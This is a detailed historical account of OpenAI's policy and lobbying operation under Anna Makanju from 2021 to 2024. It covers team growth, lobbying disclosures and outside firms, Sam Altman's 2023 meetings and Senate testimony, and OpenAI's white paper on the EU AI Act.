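# OpenAI's policy team under Anna Makanju, 2021–2024

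## Anna Makanju and OpenAI's policy work before ChatGPT

A company's public policy team follows bills and regulations that could affect the business, helps decide the company's position on them, explains its products to officials and argues for the rules it prefers. Anna Makanju, a lawyer and former foreign policy official in the Obama administration, led this work at OpenAI from September 2021 until August 2024. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until a little over a year after she started, and before then few people in government had much reason to know who the company was.

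Lobbying, the best-known part of a policy team's job, means trying to influence a particular government decision, such as a vote on a bill or the wording of a regulation. Organizations that do enough of it in Washington must file quarterly reports on what they spent and on which subjects. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Fortune (2023). But much of what a policy team does is harder to classify. A scientist might show a senator how a new model works and ask for nothing. No decision is at stake yet, but the senator's first impression of the technology comes from the company that sells it. Most of what OpenAI is known to have done in Washington before ChatGPT was this kind of briefing.

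Researchers at OpenAI did policy research, studying AI's effects and possible rules for it. This work was distinct from representing the company to governments. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the division of labor in a 2019 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. His colleagues Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell produced the underlying ideas and occasionally met policymakers. Clark spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers, and called himself a translator. He thought the usual arrangement worked badly. A company would send someone like a lobbyist or a former politician, who understood government but relied on a colleague at head office for technical knowledge, and this left both sides less informed than they could have been.

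Research and representation overlapped. The three gave that interview on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, and said it would hold back the full version for fear of misuse. Brundage described the decision as an attempt to set a norm that AI labs weigh possible misuse before publishing and be open about their reasons. Clark also described it as a press strategy. He compared OpenAI to a lawnmower manufacturer that opens its publicity by saying the mower sometimes drips oil on the grass, in the hope that reporters will then discuss the problem better.

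### OpenAI in 2021

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "benefits all of humanity", a wording that OpenAI (2026) still uses. AGI is its name for the highly capable AI it aims to build. Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023) describes AGI as AI that can think and understand at the level of the human brain. Nobody at the company had set a precise test for it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, told the journalist Steven Levy that he regretted how firmly OpenAI had committed to the term. He reasoned that GPT-3 was already general, but that the company was not comfortable calling it AGI because it wanted human-level competence.

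*What Does OpenAI Really Want?*, Levy's 2023 WIRED article, describes how a research nonprofit came to sell products. OpenAI launched in December 2015 with funding pledged by donors. Larger models needed more computing power than donations would buy, so in March 2019 it created a for-profit arm with capped profits, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the form of computing time, then another $2 billion in 2021.

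By then OpenAI had GPT-3, a text model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and was selling access to it, mostly to developers who built their own products on top. In an interview for Reboot's *Safekeeping the Internet*, Jessica Zhou, who worked on safety operations at OpenAI, mentioned copywriting tools among the many applications she saw. OpenAI had customers and a very large backer but, unusually for a company with a policy department, no product that a member of Congress or a constituent was likely to have used.

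### The policy staff before Makanju

Clark had joined OpenAI in 2016 from technology journalism. According to Entrepreneur, he worked on strategy and communications, became policy director and left in 2020. Some months later he emerged as one of the seven co-founders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, along with Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. OpenAI had lost two of its most senior policy people to Anthropic less than a year before it hired Makanju.

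Irene Solaiman "leads Public Policy at OpenAI", according to OECD's *Irene Solaiman*, an undated speaker's profile on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The present tense is weak evidence of when she held the job, because OECD's *Jack Clark* still describes Clark as OpenAI's policy director under a heading that identifies him as a co-founder of Anthropic. Solaiman was a researcher and public policy manager at OpenAI in 2019. She later spent almost a year at the property company Zillow before moving to the AI company Hugging Face in April 2022, so she had probably left OpenAI by the summer of 2021. She most likely led public policy for some months after Clark left, and was gone before Makanju arrived. It is unclear who held the job between Solaiman and Makanju, if anyone did.

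Solaiman, like Clark's colleagues, came to policy through research. She studied the social impact and fairness of AI systems and tested the GPT models for bias, and Innovators Under 35's *Irene Solaiman* (2023) honored her for work on how OpenAI released GPT-2. Brundage stayed on. He had started as a research scientist on the Policy team and rose to Head of Policy Research, according to his *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024). In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, the journalist Issie Lapowsky paraphrased a former employee who similarly described the company's staff before 2024 as high-minded intellectuals who took the mission seriously. The source was anonymous and was comparing those years favorably with what came after, so some nostalgia is likely.

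In May 2021 Will Hurd, a Republican who had served three terms in the House of Representatives, joined OpenAI's board of directors. OpenAI (2021) wrote in its announcement that its goal "requires expertise in public policy as well as technology". Hurd had a computer science degree and had co-written bipartisan legislation setting out a national AI strategy. Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, said that "AI public policy expert" was not a common title and that Hurd was one of the leading experts. Directors do not normally represent a company to officials from day to day, so OpenAI still needed someone on staff to do that.

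### Makanju's career in government and technology

Makanju graduated from Stanford Law School in 2004. She worked at two international criminal courts in The Hague, clerked for a US appeals court judge and practiced international arbitration at a large law firm. She left the firm to work as an organizer on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign, then joined his administration in 2009 and stayed in government for the eight years of his presidency.

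Her first post was at the Pentagon, where she handled policy on the states of the former Yugoslavia. She was then promoted to chief of staff of the Pentagon office that dealt with Europe and NATO. According to Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*, she later served as director for Russia at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president, and then as senior policy adviser to the US ambassador to the United Nations. After that, she advised on Europe and Eurasia in the office of Vice President Joe Biden, where her work included the Cyprus peace talks and the war in Ukraine.

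When the administration changed in 2017, she looked for another field where she could have an effect and chose technology. SpaceX hired her to help widen global access to Starlink, its satellite internet service. That work depends largely on governments, since a satellite operator needs each country's permission to sell its service there. In 2018 she moved to Facebook, where Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Anna Makanju* lists her as public policy manager for global elections and global policy manager for content regulation. She worked on election interference in the first job and, in the second, on the rules for what users may post and who should set them.

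None of these posts was in AI. Makanju's background more closely matched the former official in Clark's description of the usual corporate arrangement than the translator Clark wanted to be. She had experience of how governments make decisions, on both sides of the Atlantic, and had spent three years inside a company at odds with many of them. She told Levy that she had "lots of preexisting relationships" in the US government and in several European ones.

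### The move to OpenAI

Makanju joined OpenAI in September 2021 as head of public policy. The New York Times still called her head of public policy in June 2023, while the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju* (2023) lists her as vice president of global affairs, in charge of the company's "policy and engagement strategy". Global Affairs is OpenAI's department for dealing with governments, and it covers public policy, lobbying and partnerships with public bodies.

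Makanju has explained the move in general terms. She told Stanford Law School in 2025 that she had never planned her career and had "always" done "what seemed interesting and valuable and hopefully beneficial". In the same interview she said she was convinced that AI would transform everyone's life within a decade, probably sooner, and that she wanted to build an "infrastructure" that would spread the benefits widely. She said this nearly four years after taking the job, when such a view of AI was much easier to hold than in 2021, so it explains her decision to stay better than her decision to join.

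"We don't want this to be like previous technological revolutions," Makanju said in The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). OpenAI told the newspaper that it had learned from the technology industry's past mistakes and wanted to close the gap in knowledge between Silicon Valley and Washington. Social media companies, for example, had kept their distance from lawmakers until lawmakers turned on them. Mark Zuckerberg, Makanju's former chief executive, testified only after threats of subpoenas and public humiliation. Elections and content, her two subjects at Facebook, were central to that conflict. OpenAI concluded that it should approach officials before they had a reason to summon anyone.

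Makanju was open about OpenAI's self-interest in this. She told Levy in 2023 that if another company's AI caused harm, OpenAI would suffer too, because people saw it as the face of the technology.

The idea that a company should talk to regulators early predated Makanju, whose contribution was more practical because she knew whom to contact. She credited the idea to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written in 2015 that governments should regulate the most powerful AI tools. She also pointed to the mission statement OpenAI published in 2018, and she read its promise to put safety first as implying a role for regulators. Semafor noted that OpenAI had also written publicly about "information asymmetries between developers and regulators."

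### Outreach to lawmakers before ChatGPT

In the earliest demonstration on record, OpenAI sent Sutskever to show lawmakers DALL-E, a model that makes images from written descriptions, when it released the model in 2021. Makanju may not have been involved. The New York Times did not give the month of the visit, but OpenAI first presented DALL-E in January 2021, eight months before she started. If the visit accompanied that release, her predecessors arranged it. Sending Sutskever, who understood the model, fits Clark's advice.

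After September 2021, Altman usually represented OpenAI to government. According to *What Does OpenAI Really Want?*, very few people in government then cared about generative AI (models that produce text or images). Makanju expected OpenAI's products to change that, so she began introducing Altman to administration officials and legislators so that they would hear both the good news and the bad from OpenAI first. This aim was more modest than winning a vote but in some ways more useful to the company, because an official who first learns of a technology's dangers from its maker will probably also hear from the maker which of them matter and what can be done. A former Obama administration official who now works on AI policy described her purpose to Lapowsky in friendlier terms, saying she was trying to get OpenAI "an audience with people" and have them see it as a constructive player.

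As late as June 2023, Makanju led a team of only five policy experts, and the group was presumably no bigger in its first year. But OpenAI had more to show. It opened a research preview of DALL-E 2, a much improved image model, in early 2022, according to *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate*. ChatGPT followed at the end of November.

Very little else about these fourteen months is public. The accounts of the early introductions date from 2023, after ChatGPT had made the effort look farsighted, and rest largely on Makanju's own recollection. Neither Levy nor the Times named the officials who met Altman or Sutskever in 2021 and 2022, or reported anything that OpenAI asked of them. The most substantial policy document from the period is a 2022 white paper on the EU's AI Act, written for European officials. The Times reported that Altman had discussed AI with at least 100 members of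 Congress by June 2023, but not how many of those meetings took place before ChatGPT's launch. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, recalled Altman patiently instructing him for an hour or more, but their conversation almost certainly came after the launch because Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to him.

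## How the team grew and was organized, 2023–2024

In 2022, Makanju was introducing Altman to officials who had little reason to meet him. A few months after ChatGPT's launch, officials were calling OpenAI, which did not have enough people to answer. David Robinson, the company's head of policy planning, told the Financial Times in June 2024 that only three people handled public policy when ChatGPT already had 100 million users. When someone senior wanted a conversation, he said, "there was nobody who could pick up the phone." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure* also includes this remark.

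OpenAI told a newspaper that its Global Affairs department had grown from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 by June 2024, and that it planned to reach 50 by the end of the year, according to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*. The New York Times reported that Makanju led five policy experts in June 2023, and The Washington Post put the team at more than 20 in January 2024. If all these counts describe the same group, it roughly quadrupled between June 2023 and January 2024, then grew by up to three quarters in the next five months.

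The counts may well cover different groups. "Policy experts" could leave out assistants, people who worked on partnerships, and Makanju herself, who would all belong in a count of the department. Headlines about a "lobbying team" of 35 were even less precise. OpenAI had one registered in-house lobbyist at the end of 2023, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote that OpenAI tripled its in-house team in 2024, presumably to three. After the November 2024 election, the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration* described a Washington policy team that had just tripled to 12. The team would have had about four people before that, so most of the 35 probably worked somewhere else or on something else.

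### Who did what

Public sources name only a few of the staff. Chan Park joined in October 2023 to lead policy and partnerships for the United States and, according to Computing, Canada. He had worked in Congress for eight years, where he was an attorney on the Senate Judiciary Committee, then for a lobbying firm and, from 2019, for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman had testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee five months before Park joined.

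Sandro Gianella led the work in Europe. He joined in mid-2023 from the payments company Stripe, where he had built the public policy function for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Before that, he worked on technology regulation at Google. His speaker profile for the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF, 2025) lists him as head of policy and partnerships for Europe and the Middle East. An earlier profile from Slush, a start-up conference, mentions only Europe, so OpenAI probably added the Middle East later. OpenAI hired Gianella some months before it hired Park, which makes sense because the EU was already negotiating a binding AI law while Congress was mostly holding hearings.

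In April 2024 OpenAI recruited Pragya Misra, its first employee in India, to lead public policy and partnerships there. *OpenAI makes first India hire* (Phartiyal, 2024) relied on people familiar with the appointment, which the company had not announced. Misra came from Truecaller, a service that identifies phone callers, and had earlier led WhatsApp's campaign against misinformation at Meta. OpenAI hired her during a national election, and the next government would shape India's AI rules.

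The department also had staff in Belgium, Ireland, France, the UK, Singapore and Brazil. The Financial Times described it as OpenAI's most international unit, with people in the places where AI legislation was most advanced.

Park, Gianella and Misra all had "partnerships" as well as policy in their job descriptions. The department also had a head of strategic partnerships, Lane Dilg, who worked with both public bodies and companies, according to ViVE's *Lane Dilg*, a conference profile. Dilg had spent more than 15 years in the public sector, including a period managing a city during the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic. With both jobs, a regional head could deal with a government as a regulator and as a possible user of OpenAI's technology. This probably helped the company, since a ministry that hopes to use AI in its own services has a reason to want rules that allow it. But nothing on record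 shows OpenAI offering a partnership in return for a favorable rule.

Robinson's job is less clear. The term "policy planning" comes from foreign ministries, where planners work on long-range positions and leave daily diplomacy to others. Robinson told the Financial Times that the department's task included creating laws that both let OpenAI innovate and lead to a world where the technology is safe.

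### Communications, research and reporting lines

Makanju's Global Affairs team explained OpenAI's policy positions to officials, but a separate communications department explained them to the press. Hannah Wong, who had joined from Apple in 2021, ran that department and reported to Altman, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer*. Her team had eight members when ChatGPT launched and more than 50 when she became chief communications officer in 2024, and was larger than Global Affairs both times. In March 2024 it hired Liz Bourgeois, a former Treasury and Meta communications manager, to lead policy communications. She was the team's first employee based in Washington, according to Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI expands its communications operation*.

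Policy research stayed separate too, and Brundage remained at the company until October 2024. A former employee told Lapowsky that a divide was growing that year between the internal researchers and the policy team. Bourgeois, replying for OpenAI, said the company relied on technical input to form its policy positions. She did not describe how researchers gave that input or who settled their disagreements with the policy staff.

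OpenAI has also not said publicly whom Makanju reported to. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff about a California AI bill around September 2024, which suggests that policy fell under him by then, but Makanju had already left the post. Altman is just as plausible, because he worked so closely with her on meetings with officials.

### Outside firms

OpenAI had professional help in Washington before it had a registered lobbyist. By the spring of 2023, the law firm DLA Piper was preparing Altman for his Senate testimony, according to *OpenAI registers to lobby* (Oprysko, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023). Tony Samp, who worked on the account, was the founding director of the Senate's AI Working Group and a former aide to Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. Preparing a witness did not require anyone to register, because federal law does not count testimony to a committee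 as lobbying. On June 20, Politico Pro (2023) reported that OpenAI had still not registered but planned to hire a chief congressional lobbyist.

Samp and a colleague, Steven Phillips, began lobbying for OpenAI on October 2, and Park began the next day as its first in-house lobbyist. Politico reported their lobbying registrations on November 17, hours after OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. The company was still advertising for a congressional lead.

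Four days later, with Altman's position unresolved, a second firm started work. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) lists four lobbyists, three of them with experience in government:

- Ed Pagano had been President Obama's liaison to the Senate and chief of staff to Senator Patrick Leahy.
- Reginald Babin had been chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, until 2022.
- Casey Higgins had advised Paul Ryan, the former Republican speaker of the House, on policy and trade.

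The fourth, Hans Rickhoff, declared no earlier government post. Babin's experience was particularly relevant because Schumer was then leading the Senate's work on AI.

Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator, registered through a third firm, Hogan Lovells. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2024) dates his work from January 11, 2024, and describes the subject only as AI research and deployment. The general categories listed include copyright, patents and trademarks, which Akin Gump's registration omitted. OpenAI was already facing complaints from news publishers and artists, so copyright was probably part of the assignment.

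OpenAI had 15 outside lobbyists by the middle of 2024, up from three in 2023, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, which used data from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. The 2023 figure seems too low, because DLA Piper and Akin Gump had registered six people between them before the end of that year. Even from six, the number more than doubled in half a year.

### Spending on federal lobbying

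OpenAI disclosed $260,000 in lobbying spending for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, nearly seven times as much. This comparison exaggerates the growth because the 2023 figure covers only one quarter. Bloomberg Law reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had not lobbied Congress before that October. *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) put spending for the first quarter of 2024 at $340,000, up 30%, which implies about $260,000 for the quarter before. The last two amounts in the table come from subtracting the earlier quarters from the half-year and full-year totals.

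| Period | OpenAI's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| January–September 2023 | None reported |
| October–December 2023 | $260,000 |
| January–March 2024 | $340,000 |
| April–June 2024 | $460,000 |
| July–December 2024 | $960,000 |

Spending averaged $440,000 per quarter in 2024, about 1.7 times the level at the end of 2023. That growth was fast, but well short of sevenfold. The Center for AI Policy gives different totals, $380,000 for 2023 and $1.13 million for 2024, without explaining its method. Its higher figure for 2023 may count some money twice, because a company's own report normally includes its payments to outside firms, which those firms also report as income.

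Makanju left the post in August 2024, so only the first $800,000 of that year's total, or 45%, was spent entirely during her time in charge. Part of the later spending went to firms hired after she left, including Miller Strategies, a leading Republican fundraiser's firm, which registered to lobby for OpenAI in November. The Revolving Door Project, another advocacy group, calculated that OpenAI paid Miller Strategies $680,000 through 2025, more than it paid Akin Gump ($640,000) or DLA Piper ($590,000), both of which had started a year earlier.

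OpenAI still spent little on lobbying compared with large technology companies. In the first quarter of 2024, Meta spent $7.6 million, about 22 times as much, and Google spent $3.1 million, about nine times as much. Both companies also lobbied Congress on many other subjects, so the gap on AI alone was narrower, though outsiders can't measure it. Among companies that mainly develop AI models, OpenAI was near the top. Anthropic expected to spend $500,000 in 2024, and the Canadian company Cohere budgeted $120,000. Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, spending $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 to OpenAI's $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

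These figures cover a small part of what Makanju's department did. Split among 35 people, $340,000 is less than $10,000 each for three months' work, even before paying any outside firm. The disclosures must therefore omit most of the department's salaries, along with all its work in Brussels, Delhi and US state capitals.

The figures also exclude Altman's meetings with members of Congress. The New York Times called them a "lobbying blitz", yet OpenAI reported no lobbying for those months. Federal law treats someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for the client, and a chief executive can hold many meetings without reaching that share. For 2023 in particular, the disclosed spending is close to useless as a measure of OpenAI's access.

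OpenAI could also benefit from other organizations' spending. Microsoft spent nearly $20 million on federal lobbying over 2023 and 2024, on AI and many other subjects, by the Center for AI Policy's count. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told The New York Times that he and Altman commented on drafts of each other's memos and blog posts, and that the companies coordinated their messages before a White House meeting in May 2023. OpenAI joined BSA in July 2024, Semafor reported. BSA is a software trade association that lobbies for its members, which include Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce.

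ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a database entry on DLA Piper's work, lists four bills that the firm discussed for OpenAI. One would restrict deceptive AI content in elections, and another, the CREATE AI Act, was sponsored by Heinrich, Samp's former employer. The entry does not show whether OpenAI wanted the bills passed, amended or dropped, because lobbying disclosures do not have to include the client's position.

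### Criticism of the new recruits

As the department grew, a person who had worked with OpenAI on legislation told the Financial Times that the company had first recruited specialists in AI policy but was now hiring "run-of-the-mill tech lobbyists". The aim, the person said, was to influence legislators as Big Tech had for more than a decade. Awesome Capital's *OpenAI Expands Lobbying Army To Influence Regulation* (2024) also includes these comments.

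The known appointments partly support this. Park, Gianella and Misra had all handled policy or public affairs for technology companies, and their published biographies mention no earlier specialization in AI, whereas Clark, Brundage and Solaiman were known for writing about AI or studying it. But the change began before the expansion, with Makanju, who was not an AI specialist either. The people who run regional offices are also the most likely to have done similar jobs elsewhere. The careers of most of the 35 are unknown, so the critic may have been generalizing from the few who came to meetings.

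Makanju told the newspaper that OpenAI was not trying to "quash regulations", because its goal was to fulfill its mission and not to maximize profit. The claim about profit fit the nonprofit better than its for-profit arm. She also said that social media had left people distrustful of Silicon Valley, and that her team spent much of its time explaining why AI was different and needed different rules. Her comments addressed the team's motives, and neither she nor Robinson disputed, in their published remarks, that OpenAI was now hiring a different kind of person.

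## What the team told governments in Washington and Europe

Makanju described her team as people who explained AI to officials, and that description fits most of what OpenAI did publicly in 2023. The company approached officials before a scandal forced a meeting, demonstrated its product, sent Altman to speak for it, and told them they should regulate AI. Best of AI's *She helped OpenAI win over world leaders. Can she keep the peace?*, a summary of a profile of Makanju, credits her with a central part in this strategy. Lapowsky later called the strategy an "educational road show and charm offensive."

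OpenAI's invitation to regulate was unusual. Lawmakers expected technology executives to resist new rules, and they were friendlier to one who asked for them and more likely to ask what the rules should say.

### Altman's meetings in 2023

Altman went to Washington in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch. At an off-the-record breakfast hosted by the Aspen Institute, he took lawmakers' questions and gave them an early look at GPT-4, according to The New York Times. OpenAI released the model in March. In meetings that week, he also explained what ChatGPT could and couldn't do and told policymakers that OpenAI was on the path to AGI, or AI that could think as well as a person, Semafor reported. He later asked the Senate for rules that also distinguished between current and future models, with the strictest reserved for future ones.

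In March, Altman told Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that AI could devastate labor and cut the workweek from five days to one. In early May he joined the heads of Microsoft, Google and Anthropic for a White House meeting with Vice President Kamala Harris. On the same trip he discussed regulation and Chinese AI with Schumer.

The busiest two days came in the middle of May. Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted a dinner at the Capitol where Altman spent two and a half hours showing ChatGPT to 60 House members. He had it write a bill naming a post office after Lieu and a speech for Johnson to introduce the bill. Speaker Kevin McCarthy was trying to educate members about AI and had already taken some to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (Goba, 2023). The day after the dinner,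 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee, briefed the Intelligence Committee, and had dinner with more than a dozen senators.

By early June, Altman had spoken to at least 100 members of Congress, nearly a fifth of the total. Makanju told The New York Times that he tried "to say yes to as many of these kinds of meetings as possible." Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said other witnesses came with talking points while Altman was having a conversation. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the panel, was glad Altman had testified but did not want to be "too laudatory of his company just yet."

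Altman took a similar message to 17 cities in South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The leaders he met included Emmanuel Macron of France, Rishi Sunak of Britain and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Makanju apparently traveled with him, since the description of the podcast episode *Anna Makanju: AI and Government* refers to "her global tour with Sam Altman."

### The licensing proposal

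At the Senate hearing on May 16, for which DLA Piper had prepared him, Altman made OpenAI's best-known request. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman proposed:

- a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take licenses away;
- safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet;
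- audits by independent experts to check whether a model meets those standards.

A licensing regime needs a line between models that require a permit and those that don't. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used to build a model. He preferred to define the line by what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He thought this would be more accurate but harder. Start-ups, individual researchers and open-source projects working below the line would face lighter rules.

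He also told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the licensing scheme was meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do at the time. By that description, the scheme OpenAI was asking for would not yet have covered any of the company's products.

Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was more cautious than his spoken remarks. It suggested that the government "consider" licensing or registration, along with incentives for companies to comply, but did not request a new agency. When Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed the witnesses on creating one, Altman replied that OpenAI would be "enthusiastic". His position at the hearing therefore came partly from the senators' questions and partly from whatever his policy team had drafted.

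Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to set rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Congress adopted neither approach. Altman told Axios in 2026 that he had expected Congress to act, according to *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. By then he was arguing against mandatory government approval of new models (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, 2026).

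### Voluntary commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

In his written testimony, Altman also mentioned OpenAI's work with the Biden administration on "meaningful steps" that the two would announce. On July 21, 2023, the White House published voluntary commitments by OpenAI and six other companies. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

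Five days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and sharing good practice among companies and with governments. Makanju spoke for OpenAI in both announcements.

The commitments turned parts of the testimony, especially outside testing, into specific promises, but did not include a license, a regulator or a penalty. Those about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. This exempted GPT-4, so OpenAI had again agreed to obligations that would begin with its next generation of products.

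### Makanju's public priorities in 2024

At a conference in April 2024, Makanju said she was "extremely bullish" on governments using AI because they are the biggest providers of services, Semafor reported. She also wanted the US government to expand broadband, since people without it could not benefit from AI. Both would have helped the public but also brought OpenAI customers.

She also named deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) as a major concern. But she thought warnings about them could go too far, because people who believe anything might be fake may stop trusting real evidence.

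In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy without announcing the change. The following week Makanju told Bloomberg that the company was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity software and had held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans, according to *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). PYMNTS reported that she called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it ruled out uses like these.

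OpenAI kept its ban on developing weapons. It told The Washington Times (2024) that its policy also continued to forbid harming people, destroying property and surveilling communications. The policy still allowed much military work, including logistics and analysis.

When asked how the change might affect business with other countries, Makanju said OpenAI was "focused on United States national security agencies," according to Biddle (2025), in *Open AI's Pitch to Trump*. In February the company hired Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon and intelligence official who became its head of national security partnerships. Makanju's explanation of the cybersecurity work was reasonable, but she gave it only after The Intercept discovered the deletion. She took the opposite approach with lawmakers, who were supposed to hear the news from OpenAI first.

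### The EU's AI Act

OpenAI made its most detailed known request to a government earlier, and did not publish it. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act's central category is high-risk systems, which face strict duties that include transparency, traceability and human oversight. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) explains that the Commission meant to classify systems as high-risk by sector and intended use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, would be high-risk.

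General-purpose AI did not fit this scheme. A model such as GPT-3 can screen applicants or write poems, and its developer does not choose in advance which it will do. Lawmakers had to decide whether the strict duties should fall on the company that built the model or the company that used it for a risky purpose. Google and Microsoft wanted the company using the model to bear them. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that the developer and the company using the model should share responsibility.

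Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. According to the official record, they were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. An anonymous Commission source said they did not explain what good regulation would look like, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article based on documents released under freedom of information rules.

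In September OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, a seven-page white paper with four requests.

OpenAI's first objection concerned the high-risk label. A Council draft exempted general-purpose providers that explicitly prohibited high-risk uses, but withdrew the exemption if they had sufficient reason to think someone might misuse the system. OpenAI argued that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse, and suggested exempting providers that prohibited high-risk uses, periodically assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The objection was sound, but the proposed wording also helped OpenAI, because a provider could know that misuse was likely and keep its exemption as long as it followed the procedure.

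OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment proposed in the European Parliament. The amendment would have classified AI as high-risk if it generated text that people could mistake for human writing, or certain realistic audio or video of people. Generating humanlike text was much of GPT-3's purpose. OpenAI preferred to rely on a separate part of the EU's AI Act that required companies to disclose AI-generated content.

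OpenAI's third request was to exempt changes that made a high-risk system safer from the rule requiring a new formal assessment after any "substantial modification". If such a change turned out to cause harm, the provider would have to reverse it. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that, as a supplier of general-purpose systems, it might not face these assessments at all.

OpenAI wanted narrower definitions of high-risk uses in education and employment. It agreed that AI making hiring decisions should count as high-risk, but argued that software that helps a person draft a job description or an exam question should not, because a person reviews the result.

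When TIME published the paper in June 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had written it at the request of EU policymakers. The spokesperson added that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

Neither the white paper nor TIME's account of the meeting names Makanju. She had led public policy for a year by then, and the team was tiny, so she very likely approved the paper. No public source shows whether she wrote any of it or went to Brussels.

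### What became of OpenAI's requests

The text that Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 was its position for negotiations with the Council and the Commission, though Perrigo called it "final". The EU adopted the law in 2024, and it entered into force on August 1 of that year, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. OpenAI got most of what it wanted in both versions.

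| OpenAI's request | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Adopted law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose AI | Met, with separate duties for "foundation models" | Met, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
| No high-risk label for realistic generated content | Met | Met, with disclosure rules instead |
| Exemption for safety updates | No general exemption | No general exemption, though changes planned in the first assessment are exempt |
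| Narrower high-risk uses in hiring and education | Largely met | Largely met for AI that does not materially influence decisions |

Parliament wanted new, separate duties for developers of foundation models, its term for powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Developers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal output and disclose their use of copyrighted training data. OpenAI told TIME that it supported creating a separate category for these models. Under the adopted law, developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, which OpenAI now does. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes a further category for the most powerful models. Their developers must also report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to Callaghan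 Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*.

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told TIME about the amendment on generated content. It is much less certain that OpenAI's request caused the change. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar treatment, and in October 2022 the US government warned that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be burdensome and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). ChatGPT then took EU legislators by surprise, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. OpenAI probably had more influence on the exemption for AI that merely assists decisions, though the evidence is only that the law came to resemble its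 request. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

### Public support for rules and private objections

TIME accused OpenAI of calling for strong rules in public while lobbying in private to weaken them. OpenAI did lobby to weaken them, but the white paper dates from eight months before the Senate hearing, and Altman's objections were public by the time of his tour. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act, and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He later said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

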